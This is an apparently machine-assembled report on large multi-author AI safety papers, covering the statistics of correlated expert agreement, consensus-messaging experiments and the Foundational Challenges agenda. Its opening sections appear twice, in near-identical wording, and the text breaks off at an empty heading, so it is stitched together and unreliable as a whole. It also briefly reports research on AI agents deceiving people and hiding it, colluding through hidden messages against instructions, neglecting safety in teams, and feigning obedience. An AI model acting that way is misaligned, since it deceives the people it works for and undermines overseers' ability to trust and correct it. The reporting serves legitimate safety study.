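# Large multi-author agenda and consensus papers in AI safety

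## What these papers are and why a long author list might persuade

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues a goal that nobody intended. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in the field have published papers with unusually long author lists, some with close to a hundred names. These papers are meant partly to record what the field knows and what it should work on next, and partly to persuade. Many academics in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, regarded talk of AI catastrophe as speculation, and policymakers had no easy way to tell a fringe worry from a mainstream one. A paper by twenty-five professors is harder to dismiss than the same paper by two, whether or not it should be.

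### Terms

An agenda paper sets out open research problems for others to work on. A consensus paper presents its claims as the shared view of a group of experts. One document can do both. A sign-on statement is a short text or open letter that people sign as endorsers, not as authors. The best-known example is a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing takes a minute, while authorship is supposed to mean weeks of work and some responsibility for every claim. In practice the difference can be smaller, because long author lists often include advisory authors, who gave guidance but did little of the research or writing.

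These papers do not amount to scientific consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to organise such a consensus, and he counts the multi-author policy papers as inroads "among smaller coalitions of experts" rather than a substitute for it.

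A paper's reception depends on several qualities that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how easily an audience can recognise a concern as the kind of problem it already works on. An engineer who dismisses "rogue AI" will recognise a program that accumulates reward without doing its task, because she has seen such programs in her own experiments. Credibility is whether the audience believes that the claims rest on sound evidence and competent judgment. A warning about AI-written malware is more credible when people who have tested the malware sign it. Legitimacy is whether the audience accepts that the right people took part and that the process was fair. If only staff of American companies wrote a proposal for international rules, a Brazilian official could agree with every line and still refuse to use it as a basis for negotiation.

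Bommasani uses the words a little differently, calling a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and its result credible if the process was legitimate, grounded in evidence and free of outside coercion. The narrower senses are more useful here because a long author list does not add equally to credibility, legitimacy and legibility. It adds almost nothing to legibility, which comes from how the authors phrase the problem.

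### From six authors to nearly a hundred

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, most of them at Google and OpenAI. Much earlier writing had discussed superintelligent machines in the abstract, and the paper's main contribution was to put safety concerns in the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning. It described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or shut its eyes to a mess so that it had nothing to clean, and it sorted such accidents into five research problems. One was safe exploration (how a system can try new actions without doing damage), on which people in the field were already publishing. The paper relied on making the problems easy for machine learning researchers to understand, so it didn't need a long author list.

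*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had 26 authors from university centres in Oxford and Cambridge, from OpenAI, and from civil-society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They wrote for both governments and researchers about how attackers could use AI against computers, physical targets and political life. The range of authors mattered more here because no single discipline covers all of these subjects. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their safety claims verifiable, had nearly sixty authors.

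Papers with many authors became common only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 put AI on governments' agendas. Bommasani lists nine policy papers by larger groups from different institutions, and all but *Malicious Use* date from 2023 or later. Governments commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at the British summit of 2023. It appeared in 2025 and involved 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Other large papers from these years are *Foundational Challenges* (2024), an agenda paper for academics; *Managing Extreme AI Risks* (2024), a policy paper in *Science*; and the *Singapore Consensus* (2025 and 2026), which came out of government-hosted meetings.

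### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim to the extent that the experts would have disagreed if the claim were false. If two doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had conferred first. Co-authors have conferred, and many of them have also read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories and taken money from the same funders.

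Statisticians can put a number on what this costs. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates some quantity, that each estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

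*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) contains the same expression for experts who give probabilities instead of estimates. In Kahn's model, the accuracy of the pooled forecast is one expert's accuracy multiplied by *m*.

If we assume ρ is 0.3, the *Science* paper's 25 authors count as 25/8.2, or about 3.05 independent opinions. A hundred authors would count as 100/30.7, or about 3.26, so the extra 75 add only about 0.2 of an opinion. The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.33, however long the list grows.

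| Authors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 25 | 7.35 | 3.05 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". In an example from Kahn, two slightly overconfident experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 per cent, where the starting guess was 50. If their errors are independent, the two opinions reinforce each other and the right conclusion is 88 per cent. If their errors are almost perfectly correlated, the right conclusion is a compromise, 76 per cent. Kahn also simulated panels of up to ten experts and pooled their forecasts as though they were independent.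 This worked well when they were, but otherwise the pooled forecasts got sharply worse as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A reader who is impressed by the number of names on a paper is also treating correlated opinions as independent, and the error grows with the length of the list.

Kahn's version of the formula relies on the assumptions that the experts are interchangeable, with equal accuracy and the same correlation between every pair, and that their judgments follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. ρ is the correlation of their errors once the truth is fixed, which is different from how often they agree. Good experts with separate evidence will often agree because they are all correct. The 0.3 is also an assumption, so 3.05 is not a measurement of any real group.

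A more serious limit, to my mind the most serious for papers about AI risk, would survive even a perfect estimate of ρ.

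## What these papers are and why a long author list might persuade

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues a goal that nobody intended. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published AI safety papers with unusually long author lists, some with close to a hundred names. These papers are meant partly to record what the field knows and what it should work on next, and partly to persuade. Many academics in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, regarded talk of AI catastrophe as speculation, and policymakers had no easy way to tell a fringe worry from a mainstream one. A paper by twenty-five professors is harder to dismiss than the same paper by two, whether or not it should be.

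### Terms

An agenda paper lists open research problems for others to work on. A consensus paper presents its claims as the shared view of a group of experts. One document can do both. A sign-on statement is a short text or open letter that people endorse by signing, without being its authors. The best-known example is the single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing such a sentence takes a minute, while authorship ought to mean weeks of work and some responsibility for every claim. In practice the difference can be smaller, because long author lists often include advisory authors, who gave guidance but did little of the research or writing.

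*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. The papers in this report do not meet that definition. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to organise such a consensus, and regards multi-author policy papers as inroads "among smaller coalitions of experts" that cannot substitute for it.

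A paper's reception depends on several qualities that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how easily an audience can recognise a concern as the kind of problem it already works on. An engineer who dismisses "rogue AI" will recognise a program that collects reward without doing its task, because she has seen this in her own experiments. Credibility is whether the audience believes that the claims rest on sound evidence and competent judgment. A warning about AI-written malware is more credible when people who have tested the malware sign it. Legitimacy is whether the audience accepts that the right people took part and that the process was fair. If only staff of American companies wrote a proposal for international rules, a Brazilian official could agree with all of it and still refuse to use it as a basis for negotiation.

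Bommasani defines the words a little differently. Under these definitions, a process is legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and its result is credible if the process was legitimate, relied on evidence and was free of outside coercion. The narrower senses are more useful for judging author lists. A long list can help with credibility and legitimacy, but it does almost nothing for legibility, which comes from how the authors phrase the problem.

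### From six authors to nearly a hundred

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, most of them at Google and OpenAI. It mainly translated concerns from earlier, often abstract writing about superintelligent machines into the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning, an approach that did not need a long author list. The paper described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or switch off its own vision so that it found no mess to clean, and it sorted such accidents into five research problems. One was safe exploration (how a system can try new actions without doing damage), on which people in the field were already publishing.

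*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had 26 authors from OpenAI, university centres in Oxford and Cambridge, and civil-society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They wrote for governments as well as researchers about how attackers could use AI against computers, physical targets and political life. Their range of backgrounds mattered more here, because no expert in a single discipline could vouch for all of those subjects. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their safety claims verifiable, had nearly sixty authors.

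Large multi-author papers became common only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 pushed AI up governments' agendas. Bommasani lists nine policy papers by larger groups from different institutions, and all but *Malicious Use* date from 2023 or later. Governments commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at the British summit of 2023. The report appeared in 2025 and involved 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Other examples from these years are *Foundational Challenges* (2024), an agenda paper for academics; *Managing Extreme AI Risks* (2024), a policy paper in *Science*; and the *Singapore Consensus* (2025 and 2026), which came out of government-hosted meetings.

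### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim to the extent that they would have disagreed if the claim were false. When two doctors reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is stronger evidence if they examined the patient separately than if they conferred first. Co-authors confer as part of writing together, and many have also read the same papers, trained in the same laboratories or taken money from the same funders.

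Statisticians can put a number on what this costs. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates some quantity, that each estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

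*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The same expression appears in Kahn (2012), *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, for experts who give probabilities instead of estimates. In Kahn's model, the pooled forecast is *m* times as accurate as one expert's.

If we assume ρ is 0.3, the *Science* paper's 25 authors count as 25/8.2, or about 3.05 independent opinions. A hundred authors would count as 100/30.7, or about 3.26, so the additional 75 authors add only about 0.2. However long the list grows, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.33.

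| Authors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 25 | 7.35 | 3.05 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". Kahn gives an example in which two slightly overconfident experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 per cent, where the starting guess was 50. The right conclusion is 88 per cent if their errors are independent, because the two opinions reinforce each other, but 76 per cent, a compromise between them, if the errors are almost perfectly correlated. Kahn also simulated panels of up to ten experts and pooled their forecasts as though they were independent. This worked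 well when they were, but otherwise the pooled forecasts got sharply worse as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A reader who counts the names on a paper makes the same mistake of assuming independence, and a longer list makes it worse.

Kahn's derivation assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their judgments follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The correlation is between their errors once the truth is fixed, which is different from how often they agree. Good experts with separate evidence will agree often because they are all right. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, so 3.05 is not a measurement of any real group.

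Kahn also subtracts each expert's bias before pooling. That is a large assumption in AI safety. If people who already worry about AI are the ones who enter the field, its authors may share a bias that nobody has measured, and averaging does not remove a shared bias, however many authors there are. People who disagree with a draft also decline to sign it, and the published list does not show who declined. A hundred acceptances would be striking if only a hundred people had been invited, but the field's main conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, by Bommasani's figure, and an organiser could probably find a hundred of them to sign many different positions, including some that contradict each other. A survey with a known response rate is better evidence of what people in the field think.

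A long author list is stronger evidence when it draws on separate groups. Two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, are worth 4.55 independent opinions, which is more than a hundred authors from a single group would provide. This is a statistical reason, separate from legitimacy, to recruit across countries, disciplines and rival schools. Co-authors can also improve a draft by arguing over it, but that improves the paper's argument, which a reader can check without knowing how many people signed it.

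### What happens when people hear that scientists agree

Few readers do this arithmetic, and experiments can show how they respond instead. Most of these experiments concern climate change. According to the usual theory, the gateway belief model, a message about agreement first raises perceived consensus, which is the share of experts a reader thinks agree. The rise in perceived consensus then shifts the reader's own beliefs and worries, and eventually their support for action.

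Telling people that scientists agree changes their perception of the consensus more than it changes their own views. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read a control text, a message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, or an extended version of that message, which did no better. The message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and worry by about 0.05. It did not directly raise support for public action. The participants came from online convenience samples, were mostly graduates, and had underestimated the consensus by only 12 points on average, which left limited room for improvement. But the earlier meta-analyses that the team cites found similar effects, of 0.56 on perceived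 consensus and around 0.1 on attitudes.

Contrary to the team's prediction, the message worked better on people with lower trust in climate scientists, who had more to correct.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) studied what people conclude about scientists from how much they agree. News that 97 per cent of a field agrees could suggest that its members are skilled, or that they are biased or colluding. In a nationally representative American sample of 2,545, participants imagined five levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50 to 99 per cent, and at each level rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias on a scale of 0 to 100. In the control group of 847, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points, or about 11 points between 50 and 97 per cent agreement. Perceived skill and perceived bias also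 rose. About 45 per cent of the total effect on belief came through these judgments about the scientists, chiefly about their skill. In two further samples the share was 40 and 9 per cent, so its size is still very uncertain.

Contrary to the average, more agreement meant less belief overall for 26 per cent of participants, and the final step from 97 to 99 per cent lowered belief in 54 per cent of them. Some of that must be noise, since few people can place themselves consistently on a hundred-point scale, but near-unanimity did not impress everyone. Prior trust in university scientists, party and education did not predict who would react badly. A better predictor was whether the person came to think the agreeing scientists were more skilled. The team also tested two short texts as supplements. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points, while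 the evidence for a paragraph on institutional checks against bias was much weaker. The names on a multi-author paper therefore probably help most when readers can see why those people would know about the subject.

Consensus messages about AI have been studied less. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in the journal *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments. Messages saying that scientists agree indirectly increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages raised perceived consensus, which in turn increased favourable beliefs and hope. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought they can. These findings concern support for AI research,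 not belief in AI risk. A warning about AI offers much less hope, and it can't claim 97 per cent agreement, because surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about the danger.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

AI scientists also start at a disadvantage in persuading the public. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists with views of scientists in general and climate scientists, using the Annenberg Science and Public Health survey, a national probability panel of American adults. Respondents rated each group on thirteen items from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The survey asked 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, and asked about AI and science in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people).

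AI scientists came last in both years. In 2025, the gap in competence was modest (3.65, against 3.91 for scientists in general and 3.83 for climate scientists), but the gap in trustworthiness was much wider (2.97, against 3.56 and 3.62). Their lowest score, 2.33, was on unintended consequences. Americans seem to consider AI scientists competent enough but doubt their prudence and values. This is a problem for a long author list, which shows competence better than it shows prudence or values. However, the survey did not ask about AI scientists who warn of danger, and respondents may have been thinking of the people who build AI products.

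Politics affects people's views of AI scientists less than their views of climate scientists. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, while the gap for AI scientists was 0.28 points in 2025. Both parties may still listen to authors who write about AI risk.

### AI risk and officials

A search found no controlled experiment testing how telling people that experts agree about AI risk affects their beliefs. The closest evidence is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, which the research group AI Impacts describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The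 argument from expert opinion did worst, behind even a dummy argument about AI and music production.

A commenter on the post offered a plausible explanation. The argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the risk that experts see, but participants had started at an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11. An accurate report of expert opinion can reassure people who were already more worried than the experts. The poll was small and noisy, so its result is weak evidence.

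*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. There were only a handful of self-described experts, and those who changed their estimate lowered it. A before-and-after comparison of volunteers cannot show what caused these changes, but the experts' response is a reason not to assume that what persuades the public will persuade academics.

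There is one good field experiment on officials, though it tested a related question. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank. Some offices received expert information about AI, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the organisation. One story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The expert information came as fact sheets, which did not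 claim that experts agreed.

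## Foundational Challenges (2024): a research agenda for machine learning academics

Machine learning academics choose their own problems. To take up AI safety, they need to be persuaded that it matters, and they need a problem that they can start on with their existing equipment and that their colleagues will recognise as research. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out to supply more than 200 such problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. The agenda is about a hundred pages long, excluding references, and describes what researchers do not know about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

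### Who wrote it

Usman Anwar, then a second-year PhD student, conceived and led the project and did much of the research, writing and editing, according to the announcement he posted with David Krueger, his supervisor at Cambridge. They announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers.

The title page lists 42 authors and marks their roles. Anwar comes first, followed by 14 major contributors, 11 authors with no mark, and 16 advisory authors, including Krueger. Most of the famous authors are advisory, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Danqi Chen and Yejin Choi, prominent researchers in natural language processing. The marks disclose this role but not its extent, so a reader who trusts the paper because of Bengio's name can't tell how much he advised.

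The 42 authors came from 21 universities and a few research institutes, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation. They emphasised this, and criticised the public agendas of OpenAI and Anthropic for lacking diversity and concentrating on each company's favoured research. Correlated opinions among authors matter less for a research agenda, because its questions don't need 42 people to vouch for them. Having many authors still helps, since 42 specialists know of more open problems than two would.

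### What it contains

Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can still be unsafe, because it may lack the ability to do what it is trying to do, or because the developer may want something harmful. Assurance is any evidence that a system is safe or aligned. A challenge is foundational if assurance would be very difficult without overcoming it. The paper identifies 18 such challenges.

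| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding (7) | Learning from examples in a prompt; measuring capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; risks from agents; multi-agent safety; trade-offs between safety and performance |
| Development and deployment methods (6) | Initial training on internet text; later training for safety; evaluation; interpreting how models work; attacks through prompts; tampering with training data |
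| Sociotechnical challenges (5) | Whose values to encode; malicious use; trustworthiness; economic disruption; governance |

Each challenge has its own background, discussion of related work and list of questions. There are 214 questions in all, each meant to be roughly the size of a dissertation. One is whether developers can build "savants", models that excel in some fields but are ignorant of weapons. Another is how well governments could control AI through the supply of computing power if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

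### Writing for academics

*Foundational Challenges* assumes the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning or natural language processing, and readers can start with any challenge. It was written partly to rebut a growing feeling among academics that only companies could afford research that mattered. It also recommends the problems as good science to people with no particular interest in safety.

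The most consequential choice in "Foundational Challenges" was to give priority to challenges that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". Some of the field's traditional fears met this standard because researchers had already observed a version of them in an experiment. The pages on agents (LLMs that take actions as well as answering questions) cover deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. In one study that Anwar and colleagues cite, an agent built on GPT-4 deceived people to complete its task, even after the experimenters had told it that this was illegal, and then tried to hide what it had done. Academics who dismiss speculation about scheming AI can repeat that experiment.

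In other places the translation changed the question. Safety researchers warned in 2019 that training might produce a model that runs its own optimisation process in pursuit of a goal its developers did not choose, which they called mesa-optimisation. Anwar and colleagues discuss it as one of two explanations of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a new task from its prompt. The other is that the model matches the prompt to patterns it learned in training. They cite a proof that a transformer, the standard design for LLMs, can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent on a two-layer network if it has 2*L* layers. Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks, so a model could in principle train a small network inside itself while reading a prompt. A student could usefully go on to ask which other learning algorithms a transformer can run. But none of the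 questions listed under in-context learning on the *Foundational Challenges* website is about whether the model's goal might differ from its developers' goal, which was the original worry.

Krueger told the Alignment Forum that the agenda "is not focused on AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, although he saw a growing overlap between that and mainstream work. He added that trade-offs between safety and performance were core to existential risk, and that technical research could bring this concern into the mainstream. The paper, however, introduces these trade-offs with an example from control engineering. An academic could work on them for years without learning why Krueger cares about them. That hardly matters for topics such as measuring deception, where the research would be the same whatever the motive, but it matters a good deal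 for mesa-optimisation.

### One challenge in detail: multi-agent safety

One challenge is titled "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", and the argument for this claim comes from game theory. When each party does what is best for itself, all of them can end up worse off, as when every fishing fleet catches as much as it profitably can and the fishery collapses. Therefore, even thorough testing of one agent doesn't tell a developer how agents will behave when many of them interact.

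Anwar and colleagues divide the challenge into five problems. LLMs learn mostly from human text and very little from interacting with other agents, so nobody knows how much altruism or spite they bring to a negotiation. Many agents run on the same few models, so they could all fail at once, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) often works on several models. A group of agents might acquire abilities that no member has, which tests of individual members would miss. Agents might collude, perhaps by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. In one cited experiment, this happened even when the experimenters had told them not to. Finally, much of the research on cooperation between agents studies those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Unlike LLMs, those agents have explicit objectives, so the results may not carry over.

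Nine research questions follow, including how initial training, prompts and safety training shape an agent's behaviour among other agents, whether "watchdog" agents could detect collusion, and how to adapt contracts and reputation systems for LLMs.

The claim in the title now has good experimental support. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. Teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better but scored lower on ethics. On the consulting tasks, where another model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed.

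In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each brought the average to $1,445.

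Anthropic's Mythos Preview, working alone, wrote programs that caught about 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than programs written by a team of nine copies of it (a project manager and eight coders). The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

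The researchers attribute the teams' lower scores to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished product, notice that it missed patients, or repair it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once a regression accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, so the regression alone does not show that they caused the gap, but an intervention also supported the explanation. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the average score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news results less well, and all the models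 came from Anthropic, which also supported the research.

Srinivasan and colleagues cite *Foundational Challenges* once, in a list of work on aligning *individual* AI systems, although a section of the agenda anticipated their multi-agent research. They add that multi-agent alignment "remains ripe for exploration" and say they build most directly on work by Shen and colleagues. Their main finding, that agents left safety to somebody else, isn't among the agenda's five problems, because the agents had no conflicting interests and were not colluding. The agenda was right about the general claim, but nothing in *Aligning AI Teams* suggests that it prompted the research.

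An agenda can also have influence through its authors. Lewis Hammond, one of the 42, later led a 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite on how groups of agents fail. A count of citations to *Foundational Challenges* would miss this connection, though Hammond might have done the later work anyway.

### What the journal's approval means

The agenda appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a free online journal. In September, TMLR (2024) announced that it had accepted the agenda and awarded it a Survey Certification and an Expert Certification.

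TMLR judges papers on soundness more than importance. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should accept a paper if the evidence supports its claims and at least some readers would be interested, even if its significance is modest. The journal accepted 69 per cent of submissions in 2024, excluding those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*). Reviewers do not see authors' names, so the long author list should not have helped *Foundational Challenges*, although they could have seen most of the 42 names on an earlier version that had been online since April.

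The Survey Certification is the more meaningful of the two awards. TMLR's guidelines for reviewers reserve it for an exceptionally thorough or insightful survey, and the journal gave 28 in 2024, when it published about 908 papers. (Anwar and colleagues had said they were not attempting a comprehensive survey of any area.) The Expert Certification goes to papers by highly rated reviewers for the journal. Of the 42 authors, only Bengio is on TMLR's lists of expert reviewers, so this award probably reflects his reviewing rather than a separate judgment of the agenda.

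Other groups have since used both the agenda and its format. The Singapore Consensus took it as one of its inputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) is a similar catalogue, published in the same journal with five of the same authors. It states that, except for the two lead authors, authorship does not imply endorsement of everything in the paper. *Foundational Challenges* has no such note on its title page, so a reader cannot tell how much of it Choi or Bengio would endorse.

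### Can a developer buy safety with performance?

Anwar and colleagues chose the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs" over the more common "alignment tax", partly because they thought the older phrase suggested that a developer who pays the tax will get alignment. A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that the new phrase was better but had much the same fault, because many people would conclude from it that engineers already know how to make a system safe if they accept worse performance. The commenter worried less about researchers than about people in AI governance, most of whom would never read the caveats.

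The objection is sound. In control engineering, a designer can give up some average performance for a system that provably withstands larger shocks. No one can offer that proof for an LLM, and Krueger wrote in the same forum post that there was no way to provide high levels of assurance for the most advanced systems. The commenter suggested describing a trade-off between performance and a *lower bound* on risk. Suppose a company limits what its model can do and so cuts the lowest achievable risk of a serious accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The actual risk could still be 10 per cent, because nobody knows how to reach the minimum. A regulator who had heard only of a "trade-off" might assume that the limits had made the model safer.

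### No ranking, and a short shelf life

Foundational Challenges poses 214 questions and does not say where to start. At one four-year dissertation per question, they would take more than 850 years of work. Governance has 34 questions and the risks from agents have six, but these counts mostly reflect how finely the authors divided each subject and are no guide to its importance. The questions also vary greatly in scope. A student could make progress on which properties of a text dataset give rise to in-context learning, while "Should governing bodies aim to moderate the pace of progress in AI?" is a question for legislatures as much as for a doctoral candidate.

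The decision not to rank the list can be defended. Krueger and Anwar thought that junior safety researchers were crowding into a few topics, such as interpretability and jailbreaks, and wanted to spread them out. A ranking would have drawn them to the questions at the top. Getting 42 people to agree on which questions to include is also much easier than getting them to agree on an order. But an unranked list is little help to a funder with money for ten projects.

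Some of the agenda's questions soon became dated, including whether training on written-out reasoning robustly improves a model's ability to reason, and how well any improvement carries over to unfamiliar problems. Nine days after the journal announced that it had accepted the agenda, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and other leading developers soon adopted the approach. The first half of the question is now largely settled, but the second is still open. The contrast between LLMs and agents trained by reinforcement learning has also weakened, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning on LLMs. Anwar and colleagues had warned that progress in AI would solve some of their challenges and make others more urgent. Multi-agent safety became more urgent. They had to draw on games and simulated societies to discuss it, but by 2026 researchers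 could assemble a team of coding agents from a commercial toolkit.

### arXiv's rules

Speed therefore matters to an agenda paper, but a rule change at arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post papers before publication, has made it harder to post one quickly. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will host them. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library, moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, and arXiv blamed the change on a flood of submissions that generative AI had made quick and easy to write. The rule does not cover ordinary research papers, and 404 Media corrected an early story that implied a wider ban.

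The new rule would probably have applied to *Foundational Challenges*, which won an award for surveys. The paper appeared on arXiv about five months before the journal accepted it, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared there about nine months before publication. Under the rule, arXiv readers would have had to wait. TMLR's median time to a decision on long papers was 113 days in 2024, so the delay need not be severe, but a policy paper timed for a summit could easily miss the summit.

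Authors can post elsewhere in the meantime. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford researchers to deposit such preprints, and *Foundational Challenges* had one Stanford author among its 42. But the agenda was for machine learning academics, and far fewer of them look for new work in a university repository.

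## Managing Extreme AI Risks (2023–2024): a policy paper in Science

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out what governments and companies should do about advanced AI. The preprint, which had 24 authors and about four pages of argument, appeared on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul. This version added a 25th author, the Berkeley computer scientist Trevor Darrell.

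The text changed more than the author list between the preprint and the version published in Science seven months later. In the preprint, the authors warned of failures, such as an AI system feigning obedience, that researchers had seen "only in theoretical models". In the Science version, they changed this to "only in theory or lab experiments" and added two of their main demands, for safety cases and for rules that take effect automatically.

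### The argument

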